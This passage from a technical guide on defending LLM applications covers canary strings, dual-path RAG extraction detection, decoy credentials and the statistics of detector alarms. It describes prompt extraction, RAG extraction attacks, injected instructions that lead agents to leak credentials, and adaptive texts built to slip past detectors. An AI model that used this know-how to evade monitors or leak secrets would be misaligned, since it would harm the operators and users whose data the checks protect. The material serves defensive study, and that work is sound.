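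Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both tools on an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions about stored documents. They prepared eleven kinds of request for the system prompt, some plain and some combining up to four known techniques, and collected 1,000 requests of each kind that had extracted the prompt. A working canary should therefore have raised an alarm for nearly all 11,000.

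| Canary | Leaks detected, by kind of request |
|---|---|
| Vigil, at the start of the system prompt | 0% |
| Vigil, between two sentences of the system prompt | 0% |
| Rebuff, at the start of the system prompt | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, with an instruction about the canary | 41–94% |

The default checks failed because the model disclosed its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suggest the model did not treat the random string as part of the "instructions" the user had asked for. Both tools also enclose the string in special characters. In manual tests, the model seemed to read Vigil's characters as code comment markers, which would explain why moving the string made no difference.

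The successful version adds a line to the end of the system prompt, telling the model that it has a secret and should include it only when someone asks for its instructions. This revised check detected an average of 72% of the leaks across the eleven kinds of request.

The original canary should have appeared when the model copied its instructions, but the revised one appears only if the model recognises a request for its instructions and obeys the line about the secret. An attack that overrides this line along with the others could keep the canary out of the output, so the check shares some of the weaknesses of a secret key that the model must output.

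The revised check probably raises a few false alarms too. Rebuff flagged 3.4% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and its other scanners can account for at most 2.8%. The test does not show how well the revision would work with current models. Only about 2% of the requests also worked against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. But a developer can easily repeat the basic experiment by making an application leak its prompt and checking whether the canary leaks with it.

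Another option is to search each reply for passages of the system prompt, which works even when the model leaves out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi point out that comparing two long texts takes more computation than searching for one short string, though either takes little compared with running the model.

### Two paths for retrieved passages

Many companies connect a model to a private collection of documents. When a user asks a question, a program called a retriever selects relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In an extraction attack, a user sends many questions designed to make the model repeat these passages, and gradually reconstructs the collection.

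Comparing each answer with the retrieved passages does not reliably detect such an attack, because a good answer also resembles its sources. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, therefore mark the passages with canaries. Their system, CanaryRAG, handles each question as follows:

1. The retriever selects passages as usual.
2. The software inserts random strings at the beginnings of sentences in these passages. The strings form no words and have nothing to do with the subject.
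3. On the target path, the main model answers the user's question from the marked passages. Its answer must contain no canary.
4. On the oracle path, a second model runs at the same time. It receives one of the marked passages, chosen at random, and the user's question wrapped in an instruction to reproduce the passage. Its output must contain the canaries.
5. The software raises an alarm if either path breaks its rule.

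If R(y) is the set of canaries found in an output y, the alarm sounds when

|R(y_target)| ≥ 1 or |R(y_oracle)| < r

where r is the smallest acceptable number of canaries on the oracle path. Xie and colleagues usually set r to one less than the number planted, because a model may drop one by chance.

The second path is there for users who know about the canaries. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from its private repair manuals.

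| The user's message | Target path | Oracle path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to reset a boiler | No canary | Canaries present | The user gets the answer |
| Asks for a copy of the passages | Canary present | Canaries present | Alarm |
| Asks for a copy in a form that hides the canaries | No recognisable canary | Canaries missing | Alarm |

In the last row, the user's instruction also affects the model on the oracle path and stops it from reproducing the canaries. The oracle path thus works like known-answer detection, with the user's message as the suspect text. Only this path tests whether a text has diverted a model. The target path detects a loss of confidentiality, although Xie and colleagues describe both paths as tests of "runtime integrity".

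CanaryRAG also differs from most of the planted checks in that its strings need not be secret, and Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker may know them. The defence relies on it being hard to copy a passage faithfully on one path without also revealing or hiding the canaries on the other.

### Catching a string that arrives in pieces

If the application streams its replies, the software has to find a canary before the user sees it, although the canary may consist of several tokens. CanaryRAG divides the output into consecutive buffers B₁, B₂ and so on. Each holds up to L tokens, where L is at least the length of the longest canary. The software then searches each buffer together with the one before it:

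W_i = B_{i−1} ‖ B_i

It releases B_{i−1} to the user only if the window W_i contains no canary.

Suppose a canary is six tokens long and each buffer holds eight. The model may write the first four tokens at the end of one buffer and the other two at the start of the next. Neither buffer contains the whole string, but the window covers both buffers and does contain it. A canary is never longer than a full buffer, so it can't span more than two. This delays the display slightly, because it always runs one buffer behind the model.

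The formula compares tokens instead of characters, so it can occasionally miss a match when the model writes the same characters with a different sequence of tokens. Searching the decoded text would be safer.

The position of the canary determines how much text is released before the alarm. If the canary comes at the end of a sentence, the software may already have released the beginning of that sentence. In a test against attackers who had adapted to the defence, the system detected 88.4% of attempts when canaries were placed between passages, 93.0% when they were at the ends of sentences and 94.1% when they were at the beginnings. The last two results are nearly equal, and Xie and colleagues chose the beginnings of sentences because the alarm comes earlier.

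### What CanaryRAG achieved and what it costs

The main experiment used three assistants built on open models with three to eight billion parameters, and three collections of 500 passages each: medical conversations, encyclopedia text and biomedical questions. Two automated extraction attacks made up to 1,500 attempts on each assistant, starting from ten prompts about the collection's subject. Without these starting prompts, neither attack recovered anything from the assistants that CanaryRAG protected.

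The table compares CanaryRAG with three defences meant to limit what the model can disclose. Reranking filters out less relevant passages, and summarising replaces passages with shorter versions. RAGFort separates topics in the document index and restricts the model's wording.

| Defence | Passages recovered | Computation, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50–97% | 1.00 |
| Reranking | 48–95% | 1.06 |
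| Summarising | 10–76% | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 37–54% | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 0.2–8.8% | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG did best in all six combinations of assistant and attack. In the experiment, the attacker could continue after every alarm, which a real operator would not have to allow.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much each path contributes on the medical assistant. The target path alone detected 98.2% of ordinary extraction attempts, and both paths together detected 99.2%. Against two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, the target path alone detected 51.8% and 23.4% of attempts, but adding the oracle path raised these rates to 94.1% and 95.6%. The target path's canary, which must stay silent, was sufficient against attackers who did not expect it, but much of the protection against informed attackers came from the oracle path's canaries, which must appear.

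False alarms were rare, at 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions, and a measure of answer quality fell by at most 0.003 on a scale where the assistants scored between 0.47 and 0.65. The operator can reduce the effect of false alarms further by blocking a user only after several. If p is the false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless user triggers at least t alarms in n questions is

P(block) = Σ_{i=t}^{n} C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^{n−i}

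where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With p at 0.15% and n at 100, a threshold of three alarms would block about one harmless user in 2,000. A threshold of five would block about one in two million.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful for any one user. An employee who checks the exact wording of contracts may ask for quotations repeatedly and set off a false alarm each time. Xie and colleagues reply that exact quotation usually concerns public texts, such as laws, which need no protection. That may be true of many customer-facing assistants, but it is less plausible for assistants used inside a company.

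The delay to users was negligible because the two paths run at the same time, but the computation almost doubled. The second model had seven billion parameters, about as many as the main models in the experiment, so the relative increase in computation would be smaller for an application with a larger main model.

CanaryRAG also protects against only one kind of loss, the reconstruction of a collection. Xie and colleagues counted a passage as recovered only if the output was close to the original in both wording and meaning, and they explicitly do not promise to protect individual facts. If a company's secret is the price in one contract, the model can reveal it in a three-word answer that contains no canary.

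### Why exact matching misses altered copies

An exact search for a sentence misses translated or misspelt copies that a person would recognise. A model can translate, paraphrase or re-encode a text, or spread it over several replies. Gakh and Bahsi note that such changes defeat any detector that expects leaked text in its original form, and that a defender can hardly anticipate all of them.

The software can undo some changes before searching, for example by ignoring spaces and capitalization. It can also accept an approximate match, but then harmless text is more likely to match. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compared these options on agents that leak credentials, such as passwords and API keys. The table gives the AUC and the false positive rate of each method.

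| Method of searching the output | AUC | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for part of the string | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate match of characters | 0.80 | 11% |
| Match of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |

A probe that read the model's internal state before the model wrote anything did much better than any of these methods, with an AUC of 0.998, and flagged 1.5% of the harmless cases. Chauhan and Revankar caution that this score comes from a controlled setting in which they knew where the credentials were. The probe also requires access to the model's activations.

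### Decoy credentials in an agent's context

An agent may read a password it needs for its work in the same input as an email from a stranger. Chauhan and Revankar add decoy credentials that open nothing, a kind of honeytoken, to the text the model can see. In their prototype, the tools get the real credentials from a separate store. If a decoy appears in the agent's reply, something has led the agent to disclose credentials.

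The number of decoys determines the chance that a thief takes one. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and d decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart extracts one at random. If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability b, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = d ÷ (m + d) × (1 − b)

With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, this is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. If all the real credentials stay inside the tools, m is zero, so the fraction becomes one and the attacker also gets nothing of value.

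The calculation no longer holds if the attacker can recognise the real credential, for example because a nearby sentence identifies the key that opens the database. An attacker may also recognise a poor decoy by its length or opening characters. To make realistic decoys, Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows another in real credentials of the same format, then generate new strings with similar patterns. They protect the real credentials by adding random noise to the counts, which limits how much any one credential can influence the decoys. The noise does not guarantee that an attacker will be unable to pick out the decoys.

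### Calibrating the alarm

A detector that accepts approximate matches gives each output a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger the alarm. Chauhan and Revankar use split conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets this threshold from examples of normal behaviour:

1. They collect harmless outputs that played no part in building the detector.
2. The detector scores each one according to how unusual it looks.
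3. They choose a tolerable false positive rate, written α.
4. With n examples, they take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounded up, as the threshold.

With 999 harmless outputs and α at 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 1%. The developer does not have to guess a threshold, and the scores can follow any distribution.

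The guarantee depends on new harmless outputs resembling the old ones. If a company gives its agent a new kind of work, or an attacker changes the mix of texts the agent reads, the false positive rate may rise. The method also does not guarantee how many leaks the detector will catch.

The evidence for calibration is limited. With a target of 99%, the share of cases within the expected range was 98.4% without calibration and 99.8% with it. On this small set of scenarios, the detector caught every leak and raised no false alarms with or without calibration, so the experiment could not show an improvement in detection.

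Searching the output for canaries caught 30% of a broader mixture of attacks from public benchmarks, again without false alarms, so a decoy is better at confirming a leak than at finding every one. The complete prototype, which adds the probe and a third monitor, caught 94% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts.

The third monitor deals with credentials that leak slowly, such as one character per reply, so that no single reply contains the decoy. It estimates how much information about the secrets each reply reveals, adds up the estimates and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a limit of 10 bits. Chauhan and Revankar tested it on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. Searching for decoys detected 6% of them and the running total detected 90%, with no false blocks.

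The monitor's calculation adds at most about 4.1 bits to its estimate per reply, so reaching the budget takes at least three replies. The conversations it missed were too short to reach it. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the application saves the total between sessions.

A larger gap is that the prototype checks only the agent's replies. Agents mostly use credentials in tool calls, and an injected instruction can make an agent put a credential in a web request. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend searching each tool call before the software sends it.

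### Decoys that raise the alarm when someone uses them

A defender can avoid the problem of altered copies by detecting when a decoy is used rather than when it is disclosed. A thief may encode or split a stolen key, but must restore its exact characters to log in with it, so the service that receives the login can raise the alarm.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes this arrangement on a group of decoy servers. Files on the servers appear to hold credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. When a thief tries one on AWS, a monitoring service sends an alert, and the server's records show which address took the file. According to hrbrmstr, six machines stole 53 of these credentials over six days and tried to use each one on an AI model within ten seconds of the theft.

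The alert came quickly because the thieves were quick to use what they stole. If someone copies a key and waits a year to use it, there is no alert until then, and if someone reads the surrounding text but ignores the key, there is no alert at all.

### Fake secrets in two million prompts

In 2026, the security company Dragos used such decoys to find out what happens to prompts after they leave a customer's computer. Developers often send prompts through a router, a service that offers many models and passes each request to a company hosting the chosen one. Resellers may add further steps. The customer usually can't see who reads the prompt along the way.

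HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the experiment from July to November. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web addresses and credentials that no legitimate system would use. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes the credentials as fake logins and real AWS keys that gave access to nothing.

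UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, so when somebody tried a key, the team knew which prompt it had come from and which provider had received it. To test resellers, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through several of them and compared which routes led to later use of the secrets.

Dragos found evidence that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. In the most serious case, Cybernews reports, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to activate AI models and, according to UA.News, added user accounts to keep their access. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that some of the stolen prompts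 carried a flag that should have prevented the provider from retaining them. The counts are minimums, because a thief who copied a prompt without trying the secrets in it would have gone unnoticed.

This is strong evidence of disclosure, but it is not evidence that anyone had overridden a model's instructions. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that an override was not the cause. Moore concluded from this that the attackers were copying data where it entered the provider's system. No check on the model's output could have detected this theft.

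The type of decoy also affects what an alarm means. Someone who tries a stolen key and then searches for passwords is almost certainly an intruder. A visit to a planted web address is more ambiguous, because an automated system may have opened the link. Moore recorded such visits from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems for more than half of the requests sent to its models. They suggest that the laboratory processed the prompts in ways customers might not expect, but they do not indicate a break-in.

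OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers after the findings. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 access points until they pass new tests. It is adopting Dragos's method to check where providers forward requests. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

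Whether or not those were the three, each of these companies published an explanation, and the causes differ. According to ENTER.CO, Together AI said an exposed credential had let a third party download stored prompts, Phala said an attacker had compromised one of its servers, and Novita said a configuration error had sent some requests to another company, with no attacker involved. A decoy can show that a prompt reached someone who should not have had it, but finding out how requires the provider's own records.

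Routers can themselves steal the data sent through them. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes an earlier study in which 17 free routers touched AWS decoys that researchers had sent through them. One router also emptied a cryptocurrency account after intercepting its key. Some routers in the study behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a customer who tested one of these with a handful of decoys would have seen nothing wrong.

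## What the attacker is assumed to see

A canary string or hidden task works only while the attacker lacks some piece of information, and which piece depends on the design. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Two detectors with the same miss rate may offer very different protection if one was tested against an attacker who had never heard of it and the other against an attacker who had read its source code.

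### Six levels of knowledge

The table runs from the weakest attacker to the strongest.

| What the attacker has | Who might be in this position | Threat models at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Control of some untrusted text, and nothing else | The owner of a web page that an agent may read | MELON, *AgentSecBench* |
| Also sees answers | A user of a chatbot | CanaryRAG, ordinary attacker |
| Also sees whether an alarm was raised | A user who receives refusal messages | PromptSleuth |
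| Knows the design and its wording | Someone who has read the paper or the code | CanaryRAG and FATH, informed attackers |
| Knows the models' parameters | Someone who runs the same open models | DataSentinel |
| Knows the key | An employee, or a thief with stored prompts | DataSentinel's simulated attacker, in training only |

What the attacker can see depends largely on whether the attacker is also the user. Zhu and colleagues assume that every user's task is legitimate. Their attacker can change only what the agent's tools retrieve, such as websites, emails and files, and can't see the model's inputs or outputs. *AgentSecBench* also assumes a harmless user and an attacker who influences only retrieved text and tool outputs.

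Xie and colleagues assume the attacker is the user, who can ask a fixed number of questions and uses each answer to improve the next question. Wang and colleagues, who developed PromptSleuth, also assume a hostile user. This user starts with only the public interface and its refusal messages, but can send unlimited prompts and adapt to the responses.

DataSentinel's threat model assumes the best-informed attacker. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target instruction, the template of the detection instruction, and the parameters of both models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The attacker can also rewrite the untrusted text in any way, and lacks only the secret key. Someone with this much information can run a private copy of the detector and observe its answers and alarms, so the fifth level largely includes the levels above it in the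 table.

The levels are not strictly ordered, however. Xie and colleagues' informed attacker may know the canary strings but has no access to the system's internals, while DataSentinel's attacker knows the parameters but not the key.

The lowest level is also hard to guarantee. If an injected instruction makes an agent send the attacker an email, the attacker learns from its arrival that the injection worked. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether a detector raised an alarm, the model ignored the instruction or no agent read the page. But the attacker may be able to sign up for the application as an ordinary user and see much more.

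Some checks fail even against attackers who know little. The default canaries that Gakh and Bahsi tested missed prompt leaks, and the attacker did not need to know the canaries were there.

### What a random key buys

The keys in the DataSentinel study had seven characters. If a program draws each character at random from the 26 small letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits, the number of possible keys is

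62⁷ = 3,521,614,606,208

or about 3.5 trillion. Security engineers usually express this in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

7 × log₂ 62 ≈ 41.7 bits

Guessing the key blindly is impractical. Liu and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per text for their detector, and at that rate it would take about 89,000 years to try half the keys one at a time.

These figures depend on how the program draws the key. The default key that Liu and colleagues print has only capital letters. Seven random capitals allow 26⁷, or about 8 billion, keys (32.9 bits). Trying half of them would take about 200 years, which is still long enough to make guessing impractical. A key that a person or a language model made up could be much easier to predict.

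A 41.7-bit key is very short by the standards of cryptography. An attacker who could test a billion guesses per second on a private computer would try every key in an hour. A planted check can use such a short key because only the defender's program can confirm a guess.

Changing the key for every request makes it only slightly harder to guess. With a fixed key, an attacker who never repeats a guess has an even chance of success after about 1.8 trillion attempts. With a new key each time, that takes about 2.4 trillion. Changing the key helps mainly because a leaked key soon becomes useless.

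### Typing the key and obeying the instruction

Liu and colleagues defend their assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where it is standard to assume attackers cannot get the secret key. The comparison supports the claim that an outsider can't type the key, but not the claim that the key's appearance proves the model obeyed its instructions.

Making the key random can't establish the second claim, because the model has the key in its input while it reads the untrusted text. When the key appears in the output, the defender learns that the model wrote it. The untrusted text may have influenced the model in other ways, and its author didn't need to know the key.

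Suppose a bank asks its night guard to phone in every hour and give a password. A burglar can't guess the password, but the guard knows it and may give it correctly with the burglar standing beside him.

For a contaminated text, the chance that the key appears is at most

P(the text supplies the key) + P(the model supplies the key)

With one blind guess, the first term is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. A longer key makes it smaller but does little to reduce the second term, which depends on how the model reacts to the text.

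Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the second term can be. They optimised contaminated texts separately against three detectors, using everything their threat model allows but without knowing the real key. The injected task was sentiment analysis, and the table covers the six target tasks other than sentiment analysis.

| Detector | Contaminated texts missed |
|---|---|
| Known-answer detection with an untrained model | 18–53% |
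| Detection model trained on fixed injections | 16–43% |
| DataSentinel, trained against a simulated attacker | 0–6% |

In each of these misses, the detection model returned the right key for a text whose author did not know it. The texts were still harmful, since the working model scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on the injected task, compared with 0.92 when it received that task by itself. All three detectors used seven-character keys, so the large differences between them come from the detection models rather than from how hard the key is to guess.

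### Why an authentication code proves more

A message authentication code, such as HMAC, from which FATH borrows its random tags, also relies on a secret key. But while a planted key is the same string whatever the model writes around it, the sender computes an authentication code from both the secret key and the whole message, so a valid code for one message is useless for another.

The more important difference is what handles the key. The program that computes an HMAC follows a fixed procedure and treats the message as bytes, so instructions in the message can't change what the program does with the key. In a planted check, the same language model interprets both the key and the untrusted text as language, so the text can affect what the model does with the key.

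Formal methods for checking security protocols rely on this separation. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes a standard attacker, the Dolev-Yao attacker, who can only compose messages or try to decipher them with keys they already have. This reasonably describes someone who controls a network, because the computers at either end keep running their own programs. It doesn't cover prompt injection, where a message changes how the recipient behaves.

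*Security Without Detection* (2025) describes a defence for small networked devices that slows attackers with computational puzzles. Each puzzle is tied to the client's network address, the time and a nonce (a single-use value), and expires after 60 seconds. An HMAC protects the puzzle's integrity. These measures make it difficult to work out answers in advance or pass a puzzle to someone else. A planted check could also use keys that expire after a minute, but it would still depend on the model returning the key for the right reason.

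### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing problems. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

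Many people handle a widely used system, and an attacker can bribe one of them or buy, steal or capture a copy. Replacing a key is quicker and cheaper than replacing the whole design, so a designer should keep secret only a small part that is easy to change.

DataSentinel follows the principle in assuming that everything except the key is public. But the principle also requires that keeping the key secret be enough to keep the detector secure. The misses in the table above occurred while the key was still secret, so the detector's security also depends on how its model responds to text, which anyone with a copy of the model can study.

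MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a second run without the user's request, and it has no secret key. A developer could hide only parts of its design from the attacker, such as the existence of the second run and the wording of its neutral prompt. Choosing the prompt at random from the four kinds that Zhu and colleagues tried would add only two bits of uncertainty.

CanaryRAG comes closer to meeting the principle. It checks one path on which canaries must not appear and a second on which they must. The first depends on the attacker not knowing the design, since it caught far fewer extraction attempts from attackers who knew it. But with both paths, the system still caught more than nine in ten of these attackers' attempts.

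Some protections do not rely on secrecy. Meta has published the Agents Rule of Two, a framework that limits the combination of risky capabilities an agent may have. Meta claims that following it reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically". An attacker gains little from reading the rule, because it restricts what a diverted agent can do even if nobody detects the diversion.

### How the secrets get out

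Developers often publish the design of their checks. The code for DataSentinel is public, and Vigil, Rebuff and *Canary* are open-source programs. Publication lets other researchers find faults, but an attacker can also learn the exact wording of a check without interacting with the application that uses it.

Default settings can expose the key as well as the design. Liu and colleagues publish both their detection instruction and their default key. If a developer installs the software without changing the key, the last level in the table applies, and the key's 41.7 bits provide no protection.

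If a vendor gives a thousand customers the same key, a leak at one of them exposes the rest. The key is also included in prompts, which pass through logs and model providers. The thieves in Dragos's experiment, who copied prompts from hosting providers, would have obtained any secret key in those prompts. The model may also disclose a secret to an ordinary user. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that most models gave up a secret in their system prompt to someone who could only send messages and read the replies.

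Visible alarms erode secrecy more slowly. An attacker who sees an alarm learns that the attempt failed, and one who sees none can infer that it probably got through. Neither result reveals the key. But the attacker can divert the model without the key by finding a text that passes, and each response helps to show which texts do.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* compares a covered pit with a hidden surveillance camera. Once one intruder has fallen into the pit, others become wary of the path and may roll a heavy object ahead of them. A detector that displays an alarm is like the pit because it puts later attackers on guard. The camera can record one intruder after another while they learn little about where it is or how it works.

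### What a defender can do about it

The simplest defense against leaked keys is to generate a fresh key for every request, which makes old keys useless. An attacker can still use what they have learned about the detection model's reactions, because the model stays the same.

A developer can also keep the wording private. According to Liu and colleagues, a defender may replace the published request to repeat a string with any detection instruction whose answer the defender knows and attackers do not. A text designed around the published wording might fail against a different one. But wording is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard because it is hard to change. Each change requires measuring the error rates again, and DataSentinel's detection model may need more training because it was trained with a particular instruction. Private wording is a reasonable extra precaution if the check is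 already adequate without it.

Silent logging helps hide a check from the attacker. The program records the alarm and notifies the defender, but shows the attacker nothing unusual. This suits decoy credentials well, because a thief who tries stolen passwords expects some of them to fail. It is harder with a detector that blocks text, because a missing summary is a sign that something happened. If the program records the alarm but lets the text through, the detector stays hidden, but the injection reaches the working model. This is acceptable only if someone can still step in before any harm is done.

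The defender can also limit feedback by giving the same vague message for every kind of failure, capping the number of attempts or closing accounts that raise several alarms. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 99% for 500. A cap can therefore make a large difference, and a real attacker who learns from each failure would probably improve faster than the formula implies.

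A cap on attempts is less effective against an attacker who can spread them over many accounts or web pages. It has no effect on an attacker who tests on their own copy of the detector, which is the situation at the fifth level of the table. A defender can make such a copy harder to obtain by training a detection model and keeping its parameters private, although an attacker could still experiment on a similar model.

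### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the input to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, found that neither DataSentinel nor MELON was robust to such attackers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* also makes a broader criticism: developers usually test their defences with a fixed set of attack texts, or with weak search methods that ignore the defence. It argues that a convincing test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence's design and spends considerable resources doing so.

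This criticism applies differently to the two detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with four handwritten attacks that took no account of it, so the low attack success rates they report are for an attacker near the top of the table. Liu and colleagues had already assumed a much stronger attacker and tested DataSentinel against one. But a threat model describes only what attackers know, and a test also depends on how well they use that knowledge. Liu and colleagues left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

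Detectors still have some value, according to the 2025 study, because they stop unsophisticated attempts. This is useful if most injections come from people who copy a known pattern onto many web pages and hope that some agent will follow it. It is much less useful to a company whose assistant can move money, since someone with a good reason to attack that assistant can take the time to study its defences first.

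## What an alarm or a silence proves

A planted check sometimes flags a clean text or passes a contaminated one, so its result is only evidence for or against an injection. How likely an injection is after an alarm also depends on how common injections are in the texts the check reads. Published tests rarely use a realistic proportion of contaminated texts. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested DataSentinel on 51 contaminated texts for every clean one, whereas most texts a real application reads are clean.

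### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is contaminated, and a check flags 95% of contaminated texts and 1% of clean ones. Among a million texts, 1,000 are contaminated and 999,000 are clean. The check raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. If p is the share of texts that are contaminated, d the share of those that the check catches and f the false positive rate, then

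P(contaminated | alarm) = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The table shows the share of alarms that are true when the check catches 95% of contaminated texts.

| Contaminated texts | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The last row may be closest to the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. The true number is higher because a phrase search misses other wordings. An agent also doesn't read pages at random, and an attacker will put the text where the agent is likely to look.

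The search produced many false alarms. Of 27,860 matches, only 12,075 were real injections, and the rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem when it scanned web pages, where much of the suspicious text was educational.

An injection that would have had no effect can still set off a true alarm. When Khodayari and colleagues gave pages with injections to 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. If that rate applied to the texts that set off the true alarms in the first example, fewer than 1% of all alarms would have prevented an override. Injections written for a particular agent may well succeed more often.

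Detectors with good overall scores can have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of runs contained an attack. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true. Several detectors also flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so the share of true alarms depends on how difficult the harmless cases are as well as how many there are.

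A defender can raise the share of alarms that are true by checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for the related problem of detecting impersonation. It also recommends reporting the share of true alarms for a range of attack rates, because the actual rate is rarely known.

### What silence is worth

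In the first example, the check passes 50 contaminated texts and 989,010 clean ones. A text that passes therefore has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being contaminated, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. This greatly reduces the risk from any single text, but an application that reads a million texts a day still lets through 50 injections.

The calculation assumes that the check misses 5% of contaminated texts. A defender usually measures this rate on injections whose authors knew nothing about the check, and attackers who do know about it will choose texts that pass. DataSentinel missed 87% of the texts that Liu and colleagues optimised against it when the injected task matched the target task. With that miss rate, the chance that a passed text is contaminated is

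870 ÷ (870 + 989,010) ≈ 1 in 1,100

which is almost the same as before the check. If every contaminated text passed, the chance would be 1 in 990, slightly worse than with no check at all, because the check would have removed only clean texts.

Bayes' rule still holds in these cases, but the defender needs the miss rate for the attackers the system actually faces, which is hard to know in advance. The attack rate can also change, since people who find an attack text that works are likely to use it again.

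### Zero errors in a small test

A measured error rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true false positive rate is q, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 clean texts, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a defender needs about 3,000 clean texts without a false alarm. The same rule applies to misses on texts that contain an attack.

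Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 700 clean texts. Their main comparison includes one false alarm, on a text from the hate detection task. That is a rate of 0.14%, with an upper bound of about 4.74/700, or 0.68%. Most of their tables for individual attacks show no false alarms, which would give an upper bound of 3/700, or 0.43%.

The difference between a false positive rate of 0.14% and one of 0.68% matters when attacks are rare. If 1 text in 1,000 is contaminated and the detector catches 95% of them, about 40% of alarms are true at the lower rate, but only 12% at the higher one. A test on 700 texts is too small to show which is closer to the true rate.

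Chauhan and Revankar report that their search for decoy credentials had a false positive rate of zero on 1,000 harmless prompts. If this means there were no false alarms, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.3%.

These bounds apply only to texts like those in the sample. Later tests found that DataSentinel's rate on long documents was far above 0.68%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report a similar failure with trained classifiers. On texts like its training examples, one classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are true). But it flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security-related subjects from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so the result is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

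### Two checks instead of one

Two checks are independent if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Suppose that each misses 5% of contaminated texts and flags 1% of clean ones. If the program raises an alarm whenever either check does, an injection passes only when both miss it:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

But the false positive rate almost doubles, to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The program could instead require both checks to agree before it raises an alarm. The table again uses an assumed contamination rate of 1 text in 1,000.

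| When the program raises an alarm | Contaminated texts caught | Clean texts flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the text | 95% | 1% | 9% |
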